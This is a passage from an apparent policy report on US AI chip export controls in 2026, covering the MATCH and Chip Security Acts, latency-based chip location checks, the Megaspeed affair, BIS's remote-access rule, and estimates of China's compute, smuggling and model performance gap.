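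Banks presented all this as support for the President, saying in his summary that the bill "affirms President Trump's policy" and calling the January rule a descendant of GAIN. This helped him within his party because its online commentators had attacked the House bill as a plot against Trump. The description is partly accurate, since Trump had kept Blackwell chips out of his offer to China, but Trump would not need a law to make him keep that ban if he already wanted to.

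### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act covers chipmaking machines. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) says the act would press American allies to restrict sales and maintenance of advanced equipment bound for China. The Netherlands and Japan matter most, because ASML and several Japanese companies make tools that no American company can replace.

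American toolmakers have complained since 2022 that foreign rivals could still sell tools that they were barred from selling. Washington responded by negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments instead of applying the foreign direct product rule to Dutch and Japanese tools, an option Ben Buchanan later wished it had considered. The MATCH Act would move policy toward that option. This carries a diplomatic risk, because allies that resented their place in the diffusion rule's tiers may resent an ultimatum about their own exporters even more.

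Hawks need this bill to keep the chip ban effective. Refusing to sell China a Blackwell matters less each year if Chinese factories can make something close to it. Safety advocates who want governments to oversee chips also have an interest in the bill, because the United States can't oversee chips made in China. The bill would slow the growth in China's chip production, but it would also give Chinese toolmakers more customers.

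### How a chip can prove where it is

Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Its House sponsors include Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they had credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user.

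Location verification doesn't need a satellite receiver, which would work poorly inside a data centre and which a smuggler could feed a false signal. The simplest method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered, and records how long the exchange took.

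Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and no message in the fibre can go faster. The signal has to go out and back, so

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond.

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays.

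Suppose a company in Singapore buys chips and secretly sends them to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A server in Singapore could not get a reply from them through fibre in under 26 milliseconds. The company could make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but not closer. Relaying the messages through a computer in Singapore wouldn't help, because the number would still have to travel to Shenzhen for the chip to sign it.

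The method has limits. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler with a private chain of radio towers could reply faster than fibre allows, and a cautious inspector would assume that a chip replying in 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 km away. It is also hard to confirm which side of a border a nearby data centre is on. If the data centre is 100 km from China, only a reply to a nearby server within one millisecond would rule China out, and the chip could take much of that time to sign the reply.

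A thief who extracted the chip's secret key could put it in a cheap device in Singapore and have that device respond in place of the chip. The scheme's security therefore depends on how well the manufacturer protects the key.

An easier way to cheat is to disconnect the chip. A missing reply does not show where the chip is, and owners also take chips offline for innocent reasons such as repairs or security. But inspectors can use missing replies to decide which buyers to check. If 2,000 of a buyer's 10,000 chips stopped responding in the same week, BIS could ask to inspect them and withhold the next shipment until it had done so.

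Inspectors could also visit without any such warning. If 5% of a buyer's chips were missing, inspectors who asked to see 60 chips, chosen at random by serial number, would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of picking at least one missing chip. Getting into data centres in dozens of countries would be difficult, and would often require the permission of a government that wants the investment.

Nvidia already has its own system, Fleet Intelligence. According to Mollman and Feldman, Huang told senators in December that it could help detect smuggling by verifying the identity and location of chips beyond Nvidia's immediate customers, but that some customers and countries might not accept it. Smugglers are the least likely to accept a voluntary check. A legal requirement would remove the choice, but it would also strengthen the suspicion that led the Chinese regulator to ask in 2025 about a "back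 door" in the H20. Other foreign buyers may also dislike American tracking, which gives Huawei a selling point.

### Two uses for the same check

Hawks see location verification as a way to enforce existing law. A smuggler usually buys chips through a company in a country where the sale is legal, then moves them elsewhere. BIS can examine the buyer's papers, but it knows little about where the chips go after delivery. Regular location checks would show when chips were diverted, and exporters could no longer claim they had no way of knowing.

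Safety advocates have a longer-term use in mind, which is to help verify any future agreement between the United States and China to limit the largest training runs. Each country would want to know that the other had no hidden cluster, and a register of chips and their locations would be a first step. Timing could also show which chips are working together. Light travels 200 metres through fibre in a microsecond, so if one chip can send another a message and get a reply within 10 microseconds, the two are at most one kilometre apart and may well be in the same building.

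The two uses need very different standards of accuracy. Suppose a system covered 3 million H100s and lost track of 1% of them. Hawks would welcome a reduction in smuggling to 30,000 chips. But 30,000 H100s running for 90 days could perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the level at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights. Under a treaty with a limit at that level, almost an entire forbidden training run could go undetected.

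A treaty would also need to verify more than a chip's location. A location check would give the same result whether the chip was predicting the weather or training a dangerous model. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as records of what the chip ran or measurements of the site's power use, and they would need it for Chinese chips too. The Chip Security Act would mostly provide location verification, which both camps can use now.

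The location check also fails when a Chinese company rents a chip abroad. An Nvidia chip rented in Malaysia, for example, stays at the location listed in its paperwork. This form of access became the main subject of policy in November 2026 because of a company in Singapore.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed International buys Nvidia chips and uses them to provide computing power to Chinese companies over the internet. The US government suspects it of helping China obtain restricted chips and is investigating. On 8 November Huang acknowledged an extramarital affair. News organisations reported that it was with a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing has denied that she is a spy.

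Huang resigned on 12 November. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Huang was Nvidia's chief executive again by the end of the month, after Trump had vouched for him. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that Huang testified he never had any indication of a link to Chinese intelligence and did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips.

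On the day Huang testified, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling. He replied, "Not that I recall." Nash reports that federal investigators are examining whether chips were unlawfully rerouted, so the department may have made its statement before the inquiry was finished.

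After the allegations, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wanted to know whether Chinese intelligence had influenced Huang's views and, through him, American policy. He noted that Huang had been one of the strongest opponents of export controls (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). Nobody has produced public evidence of such influence, and Huang had an obvious commercial reason for his views. The allegations don't affect the merits of his argument that sales keep China dependent, but they made members of Congress much less willing to hear it from him.

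The affair also drew attention to how the Commerce Department had supervised Nvidia's customers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was frustrated by the department's delay in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Lawmakers criticised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick because the administration had refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to the Entity List. Two people told Reuters that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push him out. The department had restricted seven Asian companies by the end of November.

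The affair mixed smuggling with renting, which the law treats separately. Shipping a restricted chip to China without a licence is a crime, but renting out the same chip from Singapore, the business Megaspeed was known for, was widely treated as legal. Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad during the scandal because they feared that Washington would soon stop them.

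### The remote-access rule

BIS announced its limits on such rentals a few days after Huang resigned. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had already described the rule as nearly finished, so the rule did not originate with the scandal, but the scandal gave the administration a strong reason to publish it quickly.

Export law covers goods, software and technology, and renting out a machine is a service. BIS therefore regulates the chips that make the service possible. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. That equals about 760 H100s, but far fewer of Nvidia's newer chips:

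12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s.

The limit applies to the total across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work and data as one system. If a provider rents the equivalent of 300 H100s to Chinese companies at each of three linked sites in different countries, each site is below the limit, but the total of 900 is above it. Morrison Foerster advise operators to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

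The rule continues to apply after the first sale. If a data centre bought its chips for Malaysian customers and later rented them to Chinese ones, the change could require a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. A seller also can't avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign server. Export rules often ignore American parts that make up a small share of a foreign product's value, but BIS allows no such exemption here. The rule does make an exception for commercial recommender systems, software that picks the next video or product for a user.

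Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily take back chips that are already in Johor, so the rule's force depends on operators wanting to buy more.

BIS also made claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". If BIS is right, some operators broke the law while believing no control applied to them. They can object in public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

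Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to have advanced chips made abroad. Since January 2025, a factory has had to presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to show this, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

The main weakness of the rental limits is that it is hard to know who is using the chips. A Chinese customer can rent through a subsidiary or a reseller, and Huang told senators that Nvidia often cannot identify the final users because "they're not my customers". The operator renting out the chips is better placed to find out, but it has a financial incentive not to ask.

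Some members of Congress want a firmer legal basis for controlling remote access to chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would let the Commerce Department control that access directly instead of through chip sales. It was not one of the three bills that senators added to the defence bill in July, although Reuters listed it in November among at least four that lawmakers were pushing. A future administration could repeal the BIS rule, as Trump's repealed the diffusion rule, but the Act would still let BIS write another.

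### The December hearing

Huang answered questions from House investigators behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December, then testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee for nearly four hours on 3 December. He accepted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said this happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers, who build them into systems for data centres and cloud companies. He expressed "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers were not responsible, and said Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them.

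Even if this defence is true, it may help the case for the Chip Security Act, because checking Nvidia's direct customers will not find diversion that happens two or three sales later, while a check on the chip itself might. Huang also said that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about only from recent news reports.

The disagreement over legal sales was sharper. Huang argued that American companies should be able to sell older generations of chips abroad if the government allowed it. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called that "totally unacceptable". This exchange was about whether China should have chips such as the H200 at all, not about smuggling. None of the three bills would settle that question, since Banks's leaves such sales possible under stricter conditions.

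Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, endorsed the three bills that morning. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites a Politico report that he had not signalled his support before. His consent mattered because his committee oversees export controls in the Senate, and the other leaders of both chambers had already agreed. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, writes that negotiators expected to release the text within days.

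The ban on Blackwell chips was the best-established part of the package. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had passed only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Senators had put the chip measures in a package of amendments that they had not yet voted on. It was therefore up to a small group of negotiators to settle the exact definitions and choose between Mast's 30-day review and Banks's certification.

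The White House did not say whether it supported the bills. Its spokesman, Matthew Middleton, told Newsweek only that the most advanced chips "must go to U.S. SI innovators, not Chinese shell companies" and that this was not a new policy. ("SI", short for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.) Bessent had come closer to opposing the bills on 20 November, when he said that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits because "the remote access has been curtailed". His argument counts against Banks's conditions on H200 licences but not against a ban on Blackwell sales.

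Trump could veto the defence bill over the chip measures. He vetoed one in December 2020 for other reasons, and Congress overrode him. Another veto would delay the military's annual bill to preserve his freedom to allow chip sales to China that he has said he will not allow.

The main objection to using the defence bill is that a member who dislikes the MATCH Act but wants to fund the armed forces has no good way to vote against the Act. It will therefore be hard to tell from the eventual vote how many members support each measure, as it was with GAIN in the Senate in 2025. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), a column by a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argues for leaving the chip measures out to avoid harming the American chip industry.

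### What brought the majority together

Large majorities in Congress wanted tighter controls before anyone outside Nvidia had heard of the affair. The committee vote on AI OVERWATCH and the House vote on remote access both took place in January, and senators added the three bills to their draft in July. But the few people who could stop the restrictions had not agreed to them. In December 2025, White House opposition and Huang's lobbying got GAIN removed from the final bill. A year later, the White House was silent, and Huang indicated that he could support a measure of this kind.

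The scandal probably explains much of that change. On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson described "a developing consensus in Congress" for limiting China's access. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) had predicted such laws two days earlier. But a week later the committee published the licence records, which gave members a reason unrelated to Huang's private life to doubt the Commerce Department. Because both events happened in the same month, nobody can tell which one persuaded Scott.

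It also helped that control of Congress changes hands in January 2027, when bills that have not become law expire. Sponsors who had spent a year or more on their bills could either get them into the defence bill or start again.

Most of the public agreed with them, though the majority was smaller than Banks suggested. He said at the Reagan National Defense Forum in early December that over 60% of Americans opposed sending China the highest-end chips. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that some 64% of respondents in the survey wanted chip trade policy to prioritize preventing a Chinese military advantage, while 24% preferred to let American companies sell abroad. When asked directly about strict limits on sales of the most advanced chips, 57% supported them and 36% were opposed.

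The sponsors give hawkish reasons. Banks says the winner of the AI race "will determine the future of global military superiority". In Hendrix's transcript of the hearing, Scott lists smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and remote access from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where he says Chinese developers use American chips to build their models faster. Neither mentions that an American company might build an AI system it cannot control. Banks's bill also orders the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy".

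Organisations such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for safeguards on AI, instead see export limits as one part of a programme that would also bind American developers. The main provisions of the three bills cover only exports. Such groups can still support the bills, because location checks and a smaller supply of chips outside American oversight would later help with the rest of the programme.

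The hawks' and safety advocates' reasons overlap most on enforcement. A senator who fears the Chinese army and a campaigner who fears an engineered pandemic both want to know where the chips are, and they don't need to agree about superintelligence to want this. They would disagree about a bill that applied the same scrutiny to data centres in Virginia.

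## What the controls have done to China's computing power by late 2026

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that about 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips that China makes itself. These estimates, based on customs records and data on Chinese chip production, imply that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. They count chips by location, so a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents over the internet counts as Malaysian.

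To add up different kinds of chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch does this, as does ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The conversion ignores memory and software, so it probably overstates how much useful work Chinese chips do, because their software is less mature.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

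Huawei's data centre campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated in November that the campus had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Cottier and Bye started with satellite images of the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so the type, size and number of a building's cooling units show roughly how much power its machines can draw. They left out one zone of the campus because its buildings, though similar, had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. They looked for moving fans and water vapour to tell which of the other buildings were running. By August, three were running, with about 170 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei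 Horinger*.

They then worked out which chips the buildings held. Assuming that chips go into use about four months after Huawei sells them, they matched each building's opening date to estimates of Huawei's sales. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. One 910C equals about 0.76 of an H100:

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents.

The older chips bring Horinger's total to about 81,000. Colossus 2 has 1.1 million, about 14 times as much. The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's total.

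Another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, may be larger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts its computing power at 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 11% of Colossus 2's.

China has far less trouble building and powering data centres than getting chips for them. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counted more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in China, against 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026. Those totals include data centres that do no AI work, but the American lead is a little over two to one in power and about seven to one in AI compute, which suggests that China lacks chips more than it lacks places to put them.

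### How far Chinese models trail

The gap in finished models is harder to measure. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (programming the parts of software that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

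Some measurements compare the scores of the best US and Chinese models on the same date. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) covers Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figures. The state newspaper China Daily gives a later figure in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Others estimate how long ago the leading models were as good as the ones now trailing them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and Epoch AI did it for the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese.

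| Date | Measured by | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | Stanford AI Index | 2.7% |
| April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months (open models) |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6% |
| October 2026 | China Daily | About 3% |

The percentages make the gap look smaller than it is. On a test where every good model scores at least 90%, no two can be more than ten points apart, however much they differ on harder work. Measuring the gap in months is also closer to what both camps care about. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and always by between four and 14.

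A lead of seven or eight months is close to what the simple lead-time model predicts. With a sevenfold advantage in compute, the lead would be about 17 months if only compute mattered, and about eight if better algorithms reached both sides at once. The match may be luck, since the model leaves out so much.

Chinese developers may also be getting help from American models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of "distilling" an Anthropic model, which means training on its answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 did much worse at exploiting software flaws than at other work. That result is shaky, because CAISI based K3's cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. If distillation matters, chip controls only partly determine the gap between Chinese and American models. Ahmed (2026),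 in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing both the export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### What Chinese developers say they lack

In January 2026, Chinese technology leaders were playing down hopes of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). A more detailed account came from the leaked transcript of a private session in July, in which Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, answered investors' questions for about four hours. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, reports that Liang described an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

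Cunningham's calculations support that four-to-one ratio for running models. For training, which needs more raw calculation, Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends.

DeepSeek had already tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Epoch AI. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

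Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, had more success. It trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, although it found their small memory the main obstacle. Cunningham estimates the work involved from the number of parameters (the values a model learns) that LongCat uses at a time and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it learned from:

6 × 48 billion parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

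LongCat performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models. So Chinese chips can train a large model, but slowly. Cunningham estimates that a training run the size of Kimi K3's, not counting earlier experiments, would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's best chips and about five days on 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s.

### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would account for about 10% of China's training capacity from that year's chips.

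Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025 and estimates 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all compute in China, which implies a total of roughly two million H100-equivalents.

Epoch combined two estimates. One starts from indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025, which describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Some of these chips may never have reached China, and other shipments went undetected. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases did arrive. The total smuggled would then be about 190,000 if the known cases make up 80% of all smuggling, 600,000 if they make up a quarter, and 1.5 million if they make up a tenth. Epoch considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible, which is the main reason its range is so wide.

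The other estimate starts from dealers inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Reporters counted between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the known diversions. In the first, prosecutors have charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of hardware through a front company, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it to China. The second involves Megaspeed, the Singapore company behind the November 2026 scandal. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Huang does not believe the missing 50,000 were diverted, and without them the known total would fall by about 40%. By comparison,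 one plea deal covers 1,776 H100s moved by a company called Hao Global.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 is close to Epoch's, but the two are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch used part of the CNAS method. Trade statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. If the $3.2 billion gap was all spent on AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

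Epoch estimates that smuggling tripled from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the ban on the H20 in April 2025 gave buyers more reason to turn to smugglers. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of chips, many of them Blackwells, entered China illegally in the three months after the ban.

### Rented chips and stockpiles

Epoch left rented chips out of its smuggling estimate because renting was generally legal. The main published figure for rented chips is still the Institute for Progress's forecast that they will make up nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027.

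Megaspeed gives some idea of the scale. If the 86,000 chips Nvidia found at its sites were the same mix of models as the missing ones, they had as much computing power as about 190,000 H100s, more than twice that of Horinger. Some of them may not have served Chinese customers. The November 2026 remote-access rule may shrink this trade, but it is too recent to have affected current figures.

Chinese companies also legally imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and its ban in April 2025. Together, those chips had about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s.

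A bigger stockpile was in components. Before BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, Chinese firms had collected more than 10 million stacks of it, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Huawei's chips also relied on 2.9 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from TSMC, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, although American rules had stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei in 2020. A 910B needs one die and a 910C needs two, so this was enough for

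800,000 × 1 + 1,050,000 × 2 = 2.9 million dies.

Engineers who took apart a 910C found TSMC dies and Korean memory. Horinger runs almost entirely on 910Cs, so it is evidence of what Huawei can design and assemble, but probably not of what Chinese factories can make without foreign parts.

### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips this year, nearly twice as many as in 2025, with memory from several sources:

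| Chip | Memory | Units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | High-bandwidth, from foreign stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | High-bandwidth, Chinese | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | High-bandwidth, smuggled | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory, and half use slower memory that is adequate for processing a user's prompt but much less so for generating the answer.

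Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's estimated 5.9 million chips have that of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations article that argues for keeping the controls, gives similar shares of 5% for 2025 and 4% for 2026, and expects 2% in 2027.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, while the older 910C is about three-quarters as fast. Epoch thinks the 950 is slower because Huawei can no longer count on TSMC's dies and has to use SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. One flaw can ruin a whole die, so a factory with many flaws wastes less silicon on small dies. Huawei shrank each die from about 665 square millimetres to about 400. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and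 its best process fits only half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's. The 950DT has faster memory than the 910C, though, and can work directly in the 8-bit format DeepSeek uses to train its models.

Epoch expects that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. Chinese memory production should grow quickly after that, but even on optimistic assumptions Huawei would make only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Cambricon and other Chinese designers add to the national total, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory.

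### DeepSeek's live traffic

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and said the chips were already handling substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported DeepSeek's measurements in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026). Prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, yet half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds. The text then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

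Those speeds depend on reusing earlier work. For 97.2% of the input, the system had already processed the same text and could look up the result. Each chip processed about 26,000 new tokens a second, so the rate including the reused ones was

26,030 ÷ (1 − 0.972) ≈ 930,000 tokens a second.

DeepSeek put the revenue at about 118 yuan ($17) per chip per hour at off-peak prices. Epoch assumes a 950DT costs about $20,000. A chip in constant use would therefore earn back its price in about seven weeks, not counting electricity and other data-centre costs.

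This is good evidence that Huawei's chips can run a popular model commercially, but it shows little about how well they train models, which is their weakest use, or about how many DeepSeek can get. Shan and Patel (2026) wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* in October that DeepSeek could not buy the compute it needed, but they expected it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned site of about one gigawatt, part of which could open in late 2027 or early 2028.

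The published software may matter more than the traffic, because other Chinese companies can now use it and help Huawei improve its own tools, as Huang has long warned. Epoch agrees that this process could make Huawei's Ascend chips better than their specifications suggest, but finds that it has barely started and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

### China without the controls

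China's government wanted a domestic chip industry well before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chipmaking in 2014, and in 2015 it set a goal of making 70% of core components and materials at home by 2025. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that China was developing its own chips years before the AI boom.

For Chinese companies the turning point came later, in May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, according to the 凤凰网 (Phoenix) commentary *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026). This gives some support to both sides, since companies were looking for substitutes before the October 2022 rule, but an earlier American restriction had given them a reason to.

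The later controls have both helped and hurt Huawei. Bans on Nvidia's chips have brought it customers it would not otherwise have had. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, if they could get them. But bans on memory, chipmaking tools and TSMC's services limit how many chips Huawei can make. In 2026 it has more demand than it can meet, so the limits on supply matter more than the added demand.

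A rough calculation suggests how much compute China has lost overall. If Chinese customers had taken 13% of Nvidia's output in 2026, the same as their share of its revenue before the H20 ban, they would have received

23 million × 0.13 ≈ 3 million H100-equivalents.

That is more than three times Huawei's whole output for the year. Even if all of Huawei's output is attributed to the controls, which is far too generous to their critics, and smuggling in 2026 matches the previous year's 480,000, the two total only about 1.4 million. CFR reaches a similar conclusion using a different comparison. It estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

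The calculation has weak points. Beijing might have limited purchases anyway, as it did with the H200, and rented chips make up part of the difference. The calculation also covers only one year. If the controls made China's chip industry grow faster for a decade, China could eventually have more compute than it would have had without them, but nobody can yet measure that effect.

### What each camp has gained

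China has much less compute than the United States, as the hawks wanted, but the effect on its armed forces is less certain. An army mostly needs to run models, and Huawei's chips are most competitive at that. China's military could match DeepSeek's reported 16,000 Ascends with only about 1% of Huawei's 2026 production. The shortage limits how many people and companies China can serve with AI, and how quickly it can train new models, much more than it limits a buyer the government puts first.

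Safety advocates care more about how many developers can build capable models than about China's total computing power, and the controls have not obviously reduced that number. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all released models in 2026 that ranked near the best, and they publish the weights. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, and warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Cunningham estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a quarter of the level at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a closed model's weights.

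Safety advocates also hoped for time, but none of these measurements shows that anyone used the lead for safety. CAISI and Epoch compare models' capabilities and release dates, so their figures would be the same whether an American company had used those months to test its models or to build the next one sooner.
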